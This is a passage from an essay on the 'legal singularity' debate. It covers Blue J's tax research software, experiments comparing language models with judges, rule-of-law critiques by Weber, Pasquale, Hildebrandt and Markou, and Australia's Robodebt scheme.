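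Alarie gave his team six months to build a replacement around a language model. Their August 2023 release took 90 seconds to respond, and about half of its answers had problems. The company then licensed large collections of tax material and had tax experts test the answers continually. It now reports about one dissatisfied response per 700 queries. In November 2026, it had 6,500 customers and raised $176 million at a valuation of more than $700 million, according to Riehl (2026), in *AI tax research platform Blue J raises $176-million USD Series E*.

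This growth is good evidence that tax professionals want quick answers to almost any question and that software can now supply them, so it supports the part of functional completeness that concerns speed and coverage. It isn't evidence that outcomes are predictable, because the product no longer mainly predicts them. Most tax research questions already have an answer in the statutes, regulations and guidance, and the software saves people the hours it would take to find it. Courts never rule on most of these answers, so the company can't score them as it scored its old predictions. Complaints are a weak substitute, since a user who doesn't know the answer may not notice a plausible mistake. If anything, the change of product counts slightly against the original thesis, because outcome prediction worked on dozens of questions but never came close to covering tax law.

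### Language models as forecasters and as judges

A language model can be good at applying the law and bad at forecasting courts, or the reverse. In 2024 Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in the 37 cases that the court had decided so far that term and asked it to decide them. Claude agreed with the court in 27, or 73%. The court overturns roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so predicting reversal every time would usually do almost as well. But Unikowsky often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the court's in the ten cases where they differed, so some of those answers may have applied the law better even though they were wrong as forecasts.

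In *Prose and Cons*, David Abrams and Jonathan Choi tested how well a language model applies the law. They trained it on police reports of 41,332 stops from 2014 to 2024, which attorneys had coded, and had it identify the illegal stops. It was right 88% of the time overall and 95% of the time on the three-quarters of cases where it was most confident, which implies an accuracy of about 67% on the remaining quarter. The attorneys supplied the correct answers, so the study measures the model's agreement with lawyers and doesn't show how a judge would have ruled.

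In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

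*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using an invented car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided. The question was which state's law applied, and the legal test was sometimes a rule and sometimes a standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. An experiment with one invented case can't establish how often judges follow the law in general, and when the test was a standard, some of the judges' "errors" may have been defensible uses of discretion.

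Still, the result is awkward for a theory that starts from Holmes. If the law is whatever the courts will do, GPT-5 got the law wrong whenever the judges would have departed from the textbook answer, and a better forecaster would have departed from it too. If GPT-5 was right and the judges were wrong, then the law is not a prediction of what courts will do. Aidid and Alarie could accept this and argue that software should apply the law more faithfully than judges do. They would then need a reason other than forecasting accuracy to prefer the software's answer.

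## Whether a fully predictable legal order would keep the rule of law

Aidid and Alarie think the rule of law would be stronger if software could tell anyone, immediately and correctly, how the law applies to them. The rule of law is the ideal that governments exercise power through public and general laws that people can challenge. Several legal theorists think such software would weaken it. Blue J's *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)*, a summary of the book's chapter on its critics, divides them into those who think computational law reduces legal reasoning to something much poorer and those who think it would undermine the rule of law.

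### How perfect forecasts could damage predictability

Robert Weber, a law professor at Georgia State University, makes the rule-of-law argument in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* (2020). He accepts for the sake of argument that the technology is coming and imagines a program, Singulatim, that answers every legal question. The program is a black box, and people can find out what the law requires only by running it.

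Weber argues that such a program could make law less predictable in a sense that matters, because people have two different reasons to want predictable law. The first, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, is that it lets them plan their lives and avoid quarrels. The second, from John Locke, is that rulers who have to govern by settled, published laws find it harder to use their power for purposes the public would reject. This works only if people can understand the laws, ask for reasons and object. Weber calls Hobbes's version weak predictability and Locke's strong predictability.

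A dictator who published every whim in advance would provide weak predictability, since everyone could plan around the whims, but nothing would restrain the dictator. In Weber's view, Singulatim would leave people in a similar position. It could correctly predict that every official will treat the delivery driver as a contractor. But if she cannot find out why, she cannot argue that the reason is a bad one. Aidid and Alarie told the University of Toronto that future law would be far more complex and yet "operationally vastly more knowable". Weber would say that knowing the answer would not give the driver the means to question it.

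Replacing officials with software would not end arbitrary power. Lawyers have often equated discretion with arbitrary power because only human beings had power to abuse. Weber thinks a law is arbitrary when it does not serve the public and nobody could credibly claim that the public consents to it. A program can apply such a law as easily as a judge can, and there may be nobody left to hold responsible.

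Aidid and Alarie reply that the predictability Weber defends has never existed. According to Markou, they cite research showing that citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to work out what the law is. This reply mostly misses Weber's objection, because the research shows that today's law falls short on weak predictability, which Weber already concedes software would improve. It is somewhat relevant to strong predictability, since nobody can object to a law they cannot find. But it doesn't show that people could challenge the software's output.

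Weber's argument also depends heavily on his thought experiment's assumption that the software is a black box. Users of Blue J's early models could change a fact and see how the forecast changed, and language models can give reasons in ordinary prose. If officials actually acted on those reasons, and people could dispute them, most of Weber's objection would disappear. It would still apply to software that reached its answer in some other way and then produced a plausible justification.

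### Whether the same law would bind everyone

Weber's second principle is universality, the requirement that law apply generally and not single people out. He finds an early version of the dispute over general laws in the seventeenth century, when defenders of absolute monarchy argued that kings made them only because they lacked the time and knowledge to write a separate rule for each subject. Locke thought general laws also protected people from arbitrary power. Software could remove those limits of time and knowledge, so people would have to decide whether to keep general laws for Locke's reason.

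The first of two dangers Weber sees is that software would learn existing inequalities and make them permanent. It might predict that a court would dismiss a Black victim's lawsuit over police misconduct, but that an otherwise identical white victim would win. A company could use such predictions to work out how much discrimination it could get away with. Today a social scientist who found such a pattern could publish it and reformers could try to change it, but Weber fears that people would come to accept it as part of how the system works. He acknowledges that this danger arises only if the law is applied unequally, and that earlier versions of the technology could help expose and correct the bias.

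The other danger would remain even without the bias. Data analysis relies on differences between people, and with enough data everyone is unique. Weber worries that a legal system built on this would treat everyone differently and lose the idea that citizens have enough in common to live under one law.

Aidid and Alarie answer that the law already treats people differently. Taxes vary with circumstances, and negligence law expects more of a surgeon than of a passer-by. They also draw on critical legal theorists who argue that claims about "the community in general" tend to ignore groups that nobody consulted. Markou reports that they suggest that, instead of abstract equality, the law might aim for "particularistic equality", which takes account of people's differences.

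The examples help but don't quite settle whether personalised law can be universal. A surgeon has to meet a higher standard because a general rule sets that standard for all surgeons. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, whom Weber quotes, thought that a statute confiscating the goods of one man, Titius, was "rather a sentence than a law". A personalised speed limit could be either. If a published formula gives a new driver 75 km/h and an experienced one 90, both are subject to the same law, and either can complain that it puts too much weight on experience. If the limit depends on 400 variables in a model that nobody can inspect, the new driver cannot tell whether she is subject to a general rule or has been singled out like Titius. Personalised law can therefore be universal, but only if people can find out what the general rule is.

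### Someone who has to answer for the decision

The American law professor Frank Pasquale, in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), accepts that automation can save work where both the law and the facts are clear. But he thinks that due process and appeals require explanations in ordinary language from a person who takes responsibility for them. On this view, even if the driver's case is classified correctly, somebody should have to tell her why she lost and be open to criticism if the reasons are poor. Pasquale also doubts the promised savings. Weber quotes his warning that automating law often "hides the externalization of cost and risk to customers, citizens, and business rivals". For example, an agency that replaces its staff with software may save money because the people it wrongly refuses have to spend their own time correcting its mistakes.

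According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie's book treats Pasquale's defence of human legal reasoning as a defence of an elite. They think his description of lawyers as members of a shared vocation gives ordinary people only a minor role in a system that only experts can understand. They add that human reasoning has a poor record, citing the studies of US federal court rulings on whether employers had misclassified workers.

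The charge of elitism is partly fair. A driver who can't afford a lawyer gets little from a humane legal profession, and Pasquale's argument would be much weaker if it were a reason to deny her cheap advice. But the court studies don't show that accountability for decisions is unnecessary. Researchers could study the rulings because judges had published their reasons under their own names. Software trained on the same rulings could reproduce any bias in them without anyone having to defend it.

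The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Alarie also wants people to stay involved in courts. But the case for keeping people as auditors weakens as the machines improve, while Pasquale's reason for keeping them would be just as strong if the machines were perfect.

### Law that people can argue with

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher who led the COHUBICOL project, starts from the fact that law consists of written language. COHUBICOL explains that its study of data-driven law follows her view that language, text and the printing press made law as we know it possible. Words are ambiguous and legal concepts have imprecise boundaries, so people can read the same provision in different ways. Hildebrandt thinks this protects people, though lawyers usually consider it a defect. When a provision has two reasonable readings, an official can't simply apply it, and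 someone has to hear the arguments and decide. In a passage that Markou quotes, she writes that legal certainty "thrives on the need to interpret, the ability to contest".

Suppose a statute says that a worker under a company's "control" is an employee. A driver who works through an app can argue that the app's ranking of drivers is a form of control, even if nobody had that in mind when the statute was passed. She has much less room to make that argument if the software applying the statute already has a fixed definition of control. Developers who write a rule as code fix today's interpretation for future cases, and a model trained on old decisions applies their patterns to many new ones. The title of Hildebrandt's chapter "Code-driven Law: Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past" refers to these two effects.

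Hildebrandt also disagrees with Holmes about what a legal decision is. Hildebrandt describes the effect of a legal act as performative, "neither logical nor causal." When a registrar with the authority to marry two people pronounces them married, the pronouncement makes them married. It doesn't predict their marriage or cause it as a spark causes a fire. Similarly, a ruling can make the driver an employee in law, but a forecast of the ruling can't, even at 99% confidence. The forecast can still have causal effects, such as persuading the company to settle.

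She doesn't reject the technology altogether. A Jotwell review of one of her articles quotes her as saying that machine learning "may contribute to better informed legal reasoning – if done well". One of the review's concerns is that lawyers who rely on machines will lose the skills they need to check them.

In their book, Aidid and Alarie put Hildebrandt with Pasquale under the heading "Law's Unquantifiable Essence" and answer that software uses the same rules and facts as any lawyer. Markou objects that this misreads her, and he is right. Hildebrandt argues that people can dispute the meaning of a written law and make somebody decide, not that legal reasoning has a mysterious ingredient no machine could reproduce. Even a program that reasoned exactly like an excellent judge could take this ability away if its first answer were final. To meet the objection, Aidid and Alarie would have to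 explain how people could contest the software's reading of the law and who would have to listen.

Language models can generate arguments for either reading of "control", which makes such an explanation easier to give. But the driver also needs a procedure in which her argument could change the result. Blue J's summary offers a more modest reply, that computational law may not replace human judgment but can reduce uncertainty. Hildebrandt could accept that, but it is much less than a legal order in which practically every question has an immediate answer.

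### Where discretion would go

Markou accepts much of what Aidid and Alarie say about the failures of existing law, but thinks their remedy would replace law with something else, which he calls "engineered autopoiesis". Autopoiesis means self-production, and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann used the word for the way law develops out of earlier law. Judges cite statutes and past judgments, and later judges cite those judges' decisions. In an engineered version, rules, rulings and appeals would remain, but developers and vendors would have made many of the important choices before any lawyer saw the case.

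One of Markou's main claims is that software moves discretion instead of removing it. Suppose a labour agency receives 10,000 drivers' contracts a year and uses a model to estimate how likely each driver is to be an employee. Somebody has to decide which facts the model uses, which past cases it is trained on, how to handle contracts that don't fit its categories, and how high the estimate must be for a driver to count as an employee. If 1,500 drivers score between 60% and 70%, raising that threshold from 60% to 70% denies them all employee status without any change to the statute.

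A driver could appeal if an official misjudged her. Appealing against a threshold or a choice of data is much harder, because courts are used to reviewing decisions and the meaning of words. These choices are also hard to undo. Once the agency has organised its work around the system, changing the law in practice may require buying new software, and Markou warns that law could become "hostage to procurement". He expects people whose lives leave irregular or misleading records to lose most, since the system can only take account of circumstances that its data describe.

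This is Markou's most convincing point, and it doesn't depend on Luhmann's theory. It also applies to accurate software, because somebody has to choose what accuracy is measured against. But it is not necessarily a reason to prefer the old arrangement. The agency's threshold is at least a single number that a newspaper could print, whereas if 50 inspectors each apply their own, nobody may know that the thresholds exist.

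### Why delay might be useful

Markou's other main claim concerns "structured friction", his term for the time, argument, written reasons and appeals that stand between an event and a final decision. He argues that these are how law works, which is a stronger claim than the usual defense that they are burdens worth accepting for a fair result. Following Luhmann, he distinguishes expectations that people should revise when events contradict them from expectations that they keep. A forecaster should revise a weather forecast that turns out wrong, but when someone steals, courts keep the rule against theft and treat the act as a violation. Legal rules also have to change sometimes, and hearings and appeals give people time to argue about whether to keep a rule or revise it.

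If most drivers ignored a limit of 75 km/h, a system that continuously updated itself to keep traffic moving smoothly might raise the limit to 85. That could be sensible, because the old limit may have been too low, or it could let drivers change the law by breaking it. Markou fears that the system would raise the limit before anyone had asked which of these was happening. Lawmakers could partly prevent this by fixing the goal, such as a maximum number of injuries, and allowing only the limit to vary.

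Markou's argument is weaker when it treats friction in general as part of what defines law. When a driver waits two years for a hearing because the tribunal has too few members, the delay benefits neither the driver nor the law. Markou accepts that some decisions should be fast, and leaves it to politics to determine how much friction to keep. That is reasonable, but a government can't use his theory to decide which delays it can safely remove.

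The objection that a legal singularity would not be law is also weaker than it seems. Markou concludes that it should be refused because "what it promises is no longer law". Yet he concedes that real-time directives might be better than legal reasoning, and says that debate would be worth having. Someone who can't get a hearing today might happily accept a substitute for law if it treated her fairly. But she would have reason to fear losing the ability to challenge it, whether or not it was called law.

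### What Robodebt shows

Markou cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, among other cases, as evidence that courts and inquiries have already encountered the problem. From 2015 the government used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave income for longer periods, often a year, so the process spread the income evenly across the period. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove otherwise, sometimes with years-old payslips.

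In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on this kind of averaging was not valid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt fits Markou's account of discretion well. Averaging incomes changed what hundreds of thousands of people had to prove, but the decision looked like a technical detail of data matching. Removing friction also did harm, because the old process relied on staff to make further checks before the government claimed a debt.

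Robodebt is much weaker evidence against legal prediction. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and didn't try to forecast what a court would do. As early as 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals were rejecting debts calculated by averaging income. With a good forecast of their decisions, recipients would have known they had a strong case, and the government would have known to stop. The government didn't appeal against these rulings, the tribunal didn't publish them, and officials kept averaging other people's incomes. In a legal order like Alarie's, where one ruling quickly informs the answer to every similar question, the government would have found it harder to confine the rulings to the people who had won them.

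The case lends some support to Alarie, because slow courts let an unlawful scheme run for years, and some to Markou, because people had to go to court to end it. It also shows that good information about the law isn't enough when the body running the system has reasons to ignore it.

### Who would control the systems

Aidid and Alarie's 2023 book predates Markou's 2026 paper, but Markou anticipates their reply. They would probably say that these are problems of governance, and that the public can oversee how agencies buy, test and audit software. He calls this answer "not unreasonable" and proposes rules of his own. People should be able to challenge the data, categories and thresholds as well as the result. There should be time for review between detecting a possible violation and imposing any penalty. An appeal should go to a different system under a different body, because running the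 same model again would repeat the first answer.

These safeguards are compatible with much of what Alarie wants, including human auditors, but not with leaving the systems to the companies that sell them. Those companies have commercial reasons to keep their data and methods secret, and their customers may be the agency or the employer, not the driver. Alschner asks who the law of the future will be for, and the answer will depend partly on who can inspect the software and order changes to it.

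Independent review would also reduce the savings, though perhaps not by much. If software decided a million claims for $1 each, and 2% of the claimants appealed to a human tribunal at $500 a hearing, the total would be $11 million. Giving every claimant a hearing would cost $500 million. But the cheaper arrangement protects people only if those who receive wrong decisions appeal, and hundreds of thousands of Australians paid their Robodebts instead.
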